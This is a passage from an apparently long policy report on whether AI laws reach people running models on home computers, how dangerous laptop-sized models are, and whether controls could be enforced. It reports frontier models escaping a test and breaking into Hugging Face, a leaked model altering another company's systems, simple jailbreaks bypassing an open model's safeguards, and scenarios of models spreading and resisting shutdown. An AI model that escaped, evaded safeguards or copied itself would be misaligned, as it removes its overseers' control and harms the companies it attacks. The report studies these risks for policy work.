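A hobbyist who spends an evening fine-tuning a large open-weight model does not take on a frontier developer's duties. The fine-tuned model could count as a frontier model, because the definition includes compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning. But a frontier developer is defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold themselves, and the hobbyist's share falls short by a factor of many thousands.

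New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the computing. That could have covered a laptop-sized model, because distilled models are often small. But this version would have bound only developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. The home-made distillation described earlier would also have fallen far below the $5 million threshold, since 32 hours on 16 H100s would cost around $1,500 at $3 an hour per chip. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's. The amended law also puts its duties on large developers.

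Neither law regulates someone who downloads and runs a model. Their gap is that a small model with a dangerous ability could fall outside both.

### California's vetoed bill of 2024

Critics were already arguing in 2024 that a frontier rule would affect ordinary users. They were objecting to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, and the bill's early text gave them some basis for the objection.

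As first introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model that could be expected to perform about as well as the best models trained with that much compute. It defined a developer as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. Small models keep improving, so the performance test would probably have come to cover some that fit on a laptop. A literal reader could then have argued that anyone who owned a copy was a developer and had safety duties to meet before using it. The text gave some basis for this worry, though it is hard to believe that a court would have agreed with that reading.

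The legislature fixed both problems before it passed the bill. The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The bill also put duties on companies that rented out computing clusters, but only for clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, a million times as many as the graphics card in the example.

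The final bill counted a copy on somebody's own computer as a "covered model derivative" even if the owner had never changed it. But the duties fell on the original developer, which had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives caused a catastrophe. The requirement to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies that the developer controlled. So the bill would not have bound laptop owners. It would have burdened companies that published weights, and Nobel and colleagues doubt that any of them could have complied.

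Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of the critics'. He vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous.

### Rules on Chinese models

A rule can also depend on where a model comes from. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so such a rule could affect home users far more than a compute threshold does.

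Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published its model R1. The bill would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, as well as exporting American AI technology to China and doing research with Chinese institutions. Its penalties come from export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

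News reports soon warned that people could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek, which is a possible reading of the bill. If downloading a file from abroad counts as importing it, a hobbyist who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model after the ban would break the law just as a company would. This would apply even to a tiny, harmless model, because the bill has no threshold for size or ability. But a ban on imports wouldn't forbid people to keep or run copies they already had.

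It is also unclear which models would count as Chinese. DeepSeek built some of its small models on Llama, from the American company Meta, and American developers have further trained Qwen models from Alibaba, which is Chinese. A user who downloads a renamed model from an American website may not know that it was originally Chinese. The wilfulness requirement would protect many of these users from prison, but the text does not make clear which models people would have to avoid to obey it.

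Another of Hawley's 2025 bills is closer to an ordinary frontier rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, and would place its duties on developers.

In July 2026, reports emerged that Trump administration officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes these as possible export controls and other restrictions, in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. The reports contain no legal text, and the effect on a laptop owner would depend on the form of the rule. A ban on federal contractors using Chinese models would not affect the owner, while a ban on hosting the models would make them harder to download. Only a ban on using or importing them would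 bind the owner directly.

An American precedent suggests that the government could act against a software company without penalizing its users. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating copies already installed there. The department advised people to switch but said those who kept using the software would face no legal penalty. A similar order could end a Chinese AI company's American business while leaving people free to run its models at home. It would affect them less than the Kaspersky ban affected that company's customers, because a downloaded model keeps working without updates.

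### The federal safety review

The Trump administration also started a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks it is voluntary "in name only", because a company that refused could face export controls or some other intervention. The administration has released little about how the review works, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against restrictions on open models.

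The review therefore has no effect on someone running a model at home, whereas Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests would affect which models they can download.

MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign won too much. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in a policy that would let Meta skip the government's review for that reason alone. His argument is persuasive, because publishing a model makes it no safer and takes away the developer's chance to correct mistakes.

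Others say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the training data and cut off a customer, while nobody can do either once a user has downloaded an open model. A better reply is that the government could test open models with the safeguards removed, as attackers would use them.

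His own proposal is for Congress to make the review compulsory and ban models that fail it. He expects the ban to work through websites that host weights and companies that rent out computing power, which would place no legal duty on laptop owners. But he also compares it with bans on guns and child pornography, which make possession a crime. He doesn't ask for people to be prosecuted for having a model on their own computer, and a law based on his proposal would need to state whether that is a crime.

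### Britain's offence of possessing a tool

Britain has gone furthest in making it a crime to have certain AI models on one's own computer. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The tool can be a program, a service or electronic information, which is broad enough to include a file of weights.

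The offence has no compute threshold because its definition depends on purpose. The law applies to things "made or adapted" for creating these images or helping to create them. A general image model doesn't qualify merely because somebody could misuse it, but a version that its owner has fine-tuned on abuse images does, even if it fits on an old gaming computer and has not yet produced anything. The 30-billion-parameter chat model is not such a tool, so owning it is not an offence under this law.

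Some cases will be hard to decide, because hobbyists share many image models that they have adapted to produce pornography of adults, and some of these may also produce illegal images with little effort. A court would have to decide what the maker adapted the model to do, perhaps from its training data or how it was advertised. Developers and child protection charities also risk breaking the law when they check whether a model can produce illegal images. The government amended the bill in November 2025 so that it could authorise people to run such tests.

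This rule applies directly to local inference. It has attracted much less opposition than the frontier bills, probably because the tools it forbids have almost no lawful use.

### Which rules reach a laptop owner

The table sorts the rules by whether they would bind a private person who runs a model at home, and gives each rule's status as of December 2026.

| Reaches a laptop owner? | Rule | Status | Who must comply | Trigger |
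| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, for certain tools | British possession offence | Law | Anyone | Tool made or adapted to create child abuse images |
| Yes, for a hacking model; possibly for a coding agent | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Anyone | Any one of six traits |
| Possibly | Hawley's import ban | Bill | Anyone who imports | Chinese origin |
| Depends on the form | Limits on Chinese models | Reports only | Unknown | Chinese origin |
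| No | EU AI Act, rules on models | Law | Providers | 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation |
| No | California's SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| No | New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| No | SB 1047, final text | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and large computing clusters | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million |
| No | Federal safety review | Running, voluntary | Developers of closed models | Highly capable models |

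The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues belongs with the possible cases, because its loose definition of AI chips could include a gaming card.

The warning about ordinary users is therefore wrong about the frontier laws that governments have passed, but right about parts of S. 5493. The sponsors could fix most of the problem by deleting "possess" or by applying the pause's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to the precursor ban. The threshold would protect the student with the coding agent, but it would also exempt a small model built to attack hospitals. The British approach of defining the forbidden tool by its purpose would cover that model and spare the student. It would work less well for hacking than for abuse images, because security testers also need tools made for breaking into computers.

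## Whether models that fit on a laptop are dangerous

Some of the proposed rules depend on what a model can do. Amodei wants tests for dangerous abilities, and the Sanders and Casar bill lists six forbidden traits. Rules like these require a way to tell dangerous abilities from ordinary ones, and evidence about models that fit on a laptop. Researchers have mostly tested much larger models, which run on servers.

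### What makes an ability dangerous

Three questions help to draw the line:

1. How grave is the harm that someone could do with the ability?
2. How much does the model add to the tools that people already have?
3. Does a laptop-sized model keep the ability?

A model's ability is dangerous enough to consider restricting home computers only if the harm is grave, the model contributes a lot to it, and a model small enough to run on a laptop can still provide that help. Other abilities count as ordinary here, even though people may do serious wrong with them.

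California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A scam that empties a pensioner's bank account is terrible for the victim, but it is far below that threshold, and the police and the bank can respond after it happens.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that policy should depend on the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst using the paper's framework first names a specific threat and describes the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions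 behind the answer. The paper applies this framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds that most skipped some of these steps.

How dangerous a laptop model is depends on what people could do without it. Suppose a gang sends a million phishing emails and one recipient in a thousand loses $500, so the gang takes $500,000. If a laptop model writes better emails and raises the rate to 1.2 in a thousand, the gang takes $600,000, and the model has added $100,000 in losses. But if the gang could have used a hosted chatbot to write equally good emails, it would have taken $600,000 without the laptop model.

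The baseline for judging the risk of local inference should include large open-weight models on rented servers. An attacker who finds laptop models too weak can rent a server and run a better one. Using a laptop mostly adds secrecy from the company that rents out the server.

Shrinking a model also damages some abilities more than others. A small model can write fluent prose, but it stores fewer facts than a large one and makes more mistakes, which matter most in long tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step of a 32-step task right 98% of the time and a small one 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, the large model succeeds in 0.98³², or about 52%, of attempts, and the small one in 0.90³², or about 3%. Real systems can correct some mistakes, which narrows the gap. Even so, a test of short questions can greatly understate how far a small model would fall behind a large one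 in a long attack.

### How far laptop models trail the frontier

Lag is the time between a leading closed model first reaching a score and another kind of model matching it. Laptop-sized models have a longer lag than open-weight models in general, and people often confuse the two figures.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how far models that run on home computers lag behind the best models. It found that one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On a test of graduate-level science questions, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

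Data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 suggest that a model small enough for a laptop nearly matched OpenAI's o3 ten months after o3 came out. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026. It scored 145 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and o3 scored 147. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model's weights take 17.5 GB, so they fit on a gaming card or a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Ten months is only a rough estimate, because the index gives the Qwen model a range of 141 to 151. A home user would also run a quantised copy, which may do slightly worse than the hosted version.

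The best open-weight models of any size are much closer to the frontier than those that fit on a laptop. From January to May 2026, they trailed it by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a different index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take 550 GB at 4 bits each, more than four times the memory of the best-equipped laptop.

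Two organisations have measured the lag in hacking ability separately, again for large models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Models | Ability | Date | Lag | Source |
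| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit on one gaming card | General | August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters | General | February 2026 | About 10 months | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight, any size | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight, any size | General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Leading large open-weight | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
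| Best open-weight, any size | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

Applying the three-month figure to laptop models would make them look more than half a year more advanced than they are. All the figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so society may have somewhat longer to prepare than the lag suggests, if the labs warn people.

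Forecasts for home computers vary widely. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, speaker Ahmad Osman predicted that a single 32 GB gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called that forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI found its hacking skills similar to those of closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so on Osman's forecast the gaming card would be almost two years behind the frontier. If the lag were 6 to 12 months instead, the card would have the same ability by February 2027 at the latest.

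### Fraud and abuse images

A laptop model can write a scam email even if it is well behind the frontier. Puri's simulated campaigns suggest that home hardware could also produce these emails in bulk. Since small models can clearly write such emails, how dangerous they are for fraud depends on how serious the harm is and how much they add to what scammers can already do.

Attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, according to *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026). They don't necessarily run these models on their own computers. A hosted chatbot will often write a polite email about an unpaid invoice, because the request looks innocent. A local model helps an attacker more when a provider would recognise the request and refuse it, or would notice one customer writing 25,000 similar emails.

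Writing is also rarely the hardest part of running a disinformation campaign or a scam. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted that people who run disinformation campaigns struggle more to spread their messages than to produce them. A fraudster needs a list of victims, a way past spam filters and a bank account that can receive stolen money. Better text doesn't provide any of these, although a model that holds a convincing conversation for weeks could save a romance scammer a lot of labour.

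The total harm from fraud is large, but it comes from many separate crimes, each far smaller than a catastrophe. Banks can delay payments, and the police can investigate. Writing persuasive text is therefore an ordinary ability, even in a model that never refuses a request.

Abuse images come from image models, not language models, but people run both on the same home computers. Running a model locally makes a much bigger difference here. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models had considerably increased the risk of faked sexual images of real people. Making a convincing fake used to take skill and time, but now a free program can do it in seconds, and small models are good enough. Commercial services try to block such requests and can report the user, and running the model at home removes that obstacle.

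The harm to each victim can be devastating, and a single owner can make thousands of images. But the images don't put a whole population at risk, which could justify restricting general-purpose models, and a law can target the tools used to make them, as the British possession offence does. Evidence about those tools therefore doesn't justify restricting general-purpose language models.

### Hacking by large open-weight models

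The evidence on hacking has changed quickly. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues thought open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, so they could fix flaws before criminals had anything similar.

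In the first part of AISI's July tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. This part consisted of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding security flaws and breaking encryption, and each model had five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with ten years' experience in security.

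The longer second part was a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model has to break into a company network of about 20 machines through a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another large open-weight model, did worse.

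The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and few of the security tools a well-run company would have, so these results probably overstate how well the models would do in real attacks. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence about the lag than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Refusals hardly affected the results of either.

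Other testers agreed that the large open-weight models were capable but behind the best closed ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The security company Irregular found that the later Kimi K3 attacked much more reliably than GLM-5.2, which had failed every challenge in one set of tests. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported no verified successes for Kimi K3 on the hardest set of tests.

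By October, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, its GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, and Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

Anthropic researchers also examined GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains when customers distrust open weights. But Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, also found that GLM-5.3 is capable at hacking.

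The most worrying demonstration came from Epoch AI itself. Mozilla publishes security fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches its roughly 200 million users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim simply loaded a web page.

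The level has kept rising since then. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three new, better-secured simulated networks. AISI concluded that the lag between open-weight and closed models had stayed broadly the same, because the most capable models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, even though no way in had been deliberately planted.

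### Hacking by models that fit on a laptop

None of the open-weight models in those tests fits on a laptop. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that ranks models for home users. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 372 GB, about three times the memory of the best laptop. DeepSeek V4-Pro and the Kimi models also need servers or several very expensive desktops.

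Researchers have paid less attention to small models. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey of research on hacking with language models. Only about a quarter of the surveyed papers tested local or small models, while most used GPT-4 or similar hosted models.

One test that did include them drew attention in April. AISLE, a company that sells AI for finding software flaws, took examples that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant pieces of code to eight smaller or cheaper models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of the eight was gpt-oss-20b, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Its weights take about 10 GB at 4 bits, so an ordinary laptop can run it. Another open model, with 5.1 billion active parameters,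 worked out the main part of a flaw that had existed in a different operating system for 27 years.

AISLE's test is evidence that small models understand software flaws, but it is little evidence that they can attack anyone. An attacker starts with millions of lines of code and doesn't know which function is faulty, whereas AISLE showed the models the faulty one. A model that called every function faulty would also have spotted this flaw, so the result means little without tests on sound code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the test to asking someone to describe how a lockpick might work, when the hard part is making one that opens the lock. AISLE's researchers acknowledge that building working attacks might require a model like Mythos.

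SRLabs, a security consultancy, tested something closer to realistic use by having a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters review code for security flaws on a Mac laptop. *Beyond Fable* describes the SRLabs findings as "almost" comparable to those of leading cloud models, but only with the right scaffolding (software around the model that organises the work and supplies tools). The setup worked best when a cloud model helped without seeing the source code. An attacker who used it that way would lose much of the secrecy of working locally.

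Speed is another obstacle. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on The Last Ones. The AI Bench estimated that a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, would run at about 100 tokens a second on a fast Mac desktop. Writing 100 million tokens at that speed would take nearly twelve days. A real attempt would be shorter, because much of an agent's total is text that it reads, and models read faster than they write. But AISI estimated that the same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 on a hosted service, so for most criminals, renting the better model makes more sense than waiting for a laptop.

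So a laptop model can help someone who already knows where to look, but the public tests don't show one carrying out a long attack alone. It would fail the third question today for the most dangerous kind of hacking, though that could change within a year. If home computers trail the frontier in hacking by 10 to 12 months, they would reach the ability Mythos Preview had in April 2026 between February and April 2027. Long tasks are harder, which is a reason to expect a later date.

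### What open-weight hacking has added so far

Even a capable model may add little harm if attackers have easier methods. Sanabria wrote in September that criminals had not increased their use of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. He guessed that old flaws their victims had never fixed still gave criminals plenty of ways in. If so, a model that finds new flaws would mostly help attackers who face better-defended targets.

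A month later the risk looked greater. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. His argument was followed by a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, and then by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

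In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense. He also thought little separated technology companies having to work extra hard on security from public infrastructure going down. He noted that the Firefox attack was only one stage of a crime, because the criminal would also have to get victims to visit the website.

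His argument deserves some weight, since people had predicted disaster if such a model became public. But two or three months is a short trial, and a rise in published flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders found them, or with which models. Open models help both groups. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. In the same article, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

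Hacking can meet the standard for grave harm, because one attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill many people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Large open-weight models probably add to that risk now, though nobody has measured how much. A model on a laptop adds less, because the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe can also most easily rent or buy a server to run a larger one.

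### Biological weapons

A single user could do the most damage with biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or similar weapon. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself. Both companies described this as a precaution, and neither had shown that its model could enable a novice to carry out a biological attack.

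Models that run on a laptop may now be reaching the general level of those models. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 scores 143 and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 145, a difference well within the margin of error. No company monitors how the laptop's owner uses the model, and the owner can remove any refusals that the developer trained into it. By this reasoning, people can already run at home the kind of model that two cautious companies were unwilling to offer without extra protection.

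The argument has a gap, because a general score doesn't measure knowledge of biology. Small models often reason well but know fewer obscure facts, and a laboratory procedure can fail for lack of one such fact. A user can supply some of the missing facts by giving the model scientific papers. The index doesn't show how the two compare at helping someone make a pathogen.

An experiment with people gives better evidence about what the mid-2025 models added. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. Because the second group had the internet, the trial measured marginal risk directly.

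The models made no significant difference. In the group that used them, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group that had only the internet. The obstacle for most participants was evidently the laboratory work, which is hard to learn from text.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers would have needed around 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

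The trial is out of date as evidence about frontier models, but it has become more relevant to laptops, which now run models with roughly the same general ability as those it tested. It can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist, who would not face the obstacle that stopped most of the novices.

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker with plenty of money could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. This evidence is unusually relevant because the model fits on the best laptops and the researchers didn't assume that its safeguards would last.

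The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its own threshold for high risk. The altered model may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, and another team might have found a more effective way to train the model. But the method was demanding, and few developers of open-weight models have published anything as thorough.

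This reassuring result for one laptop-sized model doesn't guarantee the same result for the next, because such models improve quickly. Less than seven months after OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored four points higher on Epoch AI's index and needed less than a third of the memory.

The evidence doesn't show that laptop models give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. But the potential harm is so great that even a small increase in risk would matter, and the trial can't rule one out. If the lag stays at about ten months, laptops will be able to run models as capable as the frontier models of early 2026 around the end of that year or soon after. Neither the trial nor the gpt-oss tests covered models that capable. New tests of small models would therefore be most valuable in biology, especially tests that include trained users and assume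 that somebody has removed the refusals.

### Loss of control

The last danger is that, even without a malicious user, a model might pursue aims its owner never gave it, resist being shut down, and spread to other machines. OpenAI's models did something close to pursuing such aims in July, when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Those were frontier models running in a data centre, and a company was able to stop them.

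A model on a laptop would be harder for anyone else to stop but has much less ability to escape. To spread, it would have to break into other computers, find ones with enough memory, and keep working for days without a mistake that gave it away. Copying the file would be the easy part, since a 17.5 GB model would take about 23 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Running it would be harder to hide, because it would fill most of the memory on a typical computer and slow everything else down.

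Much larger open-weight models struggle with this kind of long, independent work. GLM-5.2 got stuck about a third of the way through an attack on an undefended network. Mantell and Stewart also describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six leading models realistic tasks from its staff's work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. A model small enough for a laptop would probably do worse in both tests.

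Loss of control is therefore the weakest reason to restrict laptop models today, even though it is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to limit frontier training. They fear superintelligence, and no laptop model is close to that. Open weights would matter more if small models became able to keep running and copy themselves without human help, because no company could switch off every copy. Tests of long tasks, such as AISI's simulated attacks, could reveal that ability before the developer released the model.

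## Whether rules on home computers could be enforced

If a model small enough to run on a laptop became dangerous enough to ban, the authorities would have to find the people running it, or prevent people from getting the model file and the hardware. Finding users would be hard, because a model that runs offline sends no data to anyone.

### What an outsider can see

Someone who runs a model at home may need the internet only once, to download the file. Their internet provider can see a large transfer from a site such as Hugging Face, but encryption hides which file it was. A friend could also hand over the model on a memory stick.

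A desktop with a top gaming card may draw around 600 watts when it runs a language model and about as much when it renders a demanding game or exports a video, so readings from the home's electricity meter can't be used to tell these apart. Counting the chip's operations wouldn't help much either. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 2 × 30 billion × 270 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to write a 200-word email, which is about 270 tokens. A card that performs 10¹³ operations a second during a game does that many in under two seconds.

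Data centres are much easier to monitor than home computers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains. A cloud company already records which chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 150 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 250 gaming desktops at full power. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, and inspectors can visit. Researchers have also built software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and chip activity, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

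Even if software could recognise inference on home computers with 95% accuracy, most of the computers it flagged would not be running a banned model. Suppose it checked 10 million computers, 10,000 of which ran a banned model. It would flag 9,500 of those, but also 5% of the other 9.99 million, or about 500,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged computers would be running one.

The authorities would also need monitoring software on each computer to collect the data. Microsoft and Apple could build this software into their operating systems and have it detect popular programs for running models. But an owner can often install Linux, a free operating system that anyone may modify, or alter the program that runs the model so that the monitor no longer detects it. Phones and games consoles are easier to control because their makers largely decide what software they run.

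### Controls built into chips

Governments could instead require chips that restrict their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods for governing AI. The table gives some of those ratings and the main obstacle to using each method on a home computer.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Obstacle at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing records | In use | No company is renting out the computer |
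| Power metering | Usable for rough detection | Inference looks like gaming |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | There are too many homes |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers | Near-term | An offline chip doesn't reply |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Games use many operations too |
| Licences that expire and disable the chip | Needs research | Existing chips lack the circuits |

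The review's detailed chip designs are for data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. The review also describes a security technology from the chip designer ARM as potentially useful for monitoring inference on small devices, but that is far from a working control on laptops.

The review cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip companies started now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Computers sold without them could keep running models, including any new ones small enough to fit on those computers.

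Owners could also attack the chip, for example by disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence. Samar Ansari, the computer scientist who wrote the review, argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could later find signs of tampering. Neither point helps much with home computers, because a home user needs only one altered chip and nobody inspects it.

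Some researchers who want controls in AI chips would leave out gaming cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, which would prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer cards, much as the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so controls on new ones would hardly hamper malicious users. If small amounts of computing power turned out to be a serious threat, Aarne and Petrie would rely on the police and intelligence agencies.

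They accept that malicious people could use gaming cards to run and fine-tune models, but they expect controls in data centres to keep the weights of powerful models away from such people. Those controls can't do this once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. They also mention a small tax on general-purpose chips as a milder measure. It would encourage companies to sell devices that run only limited kinds of software, as games consoles do.

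### Slowing a chip down

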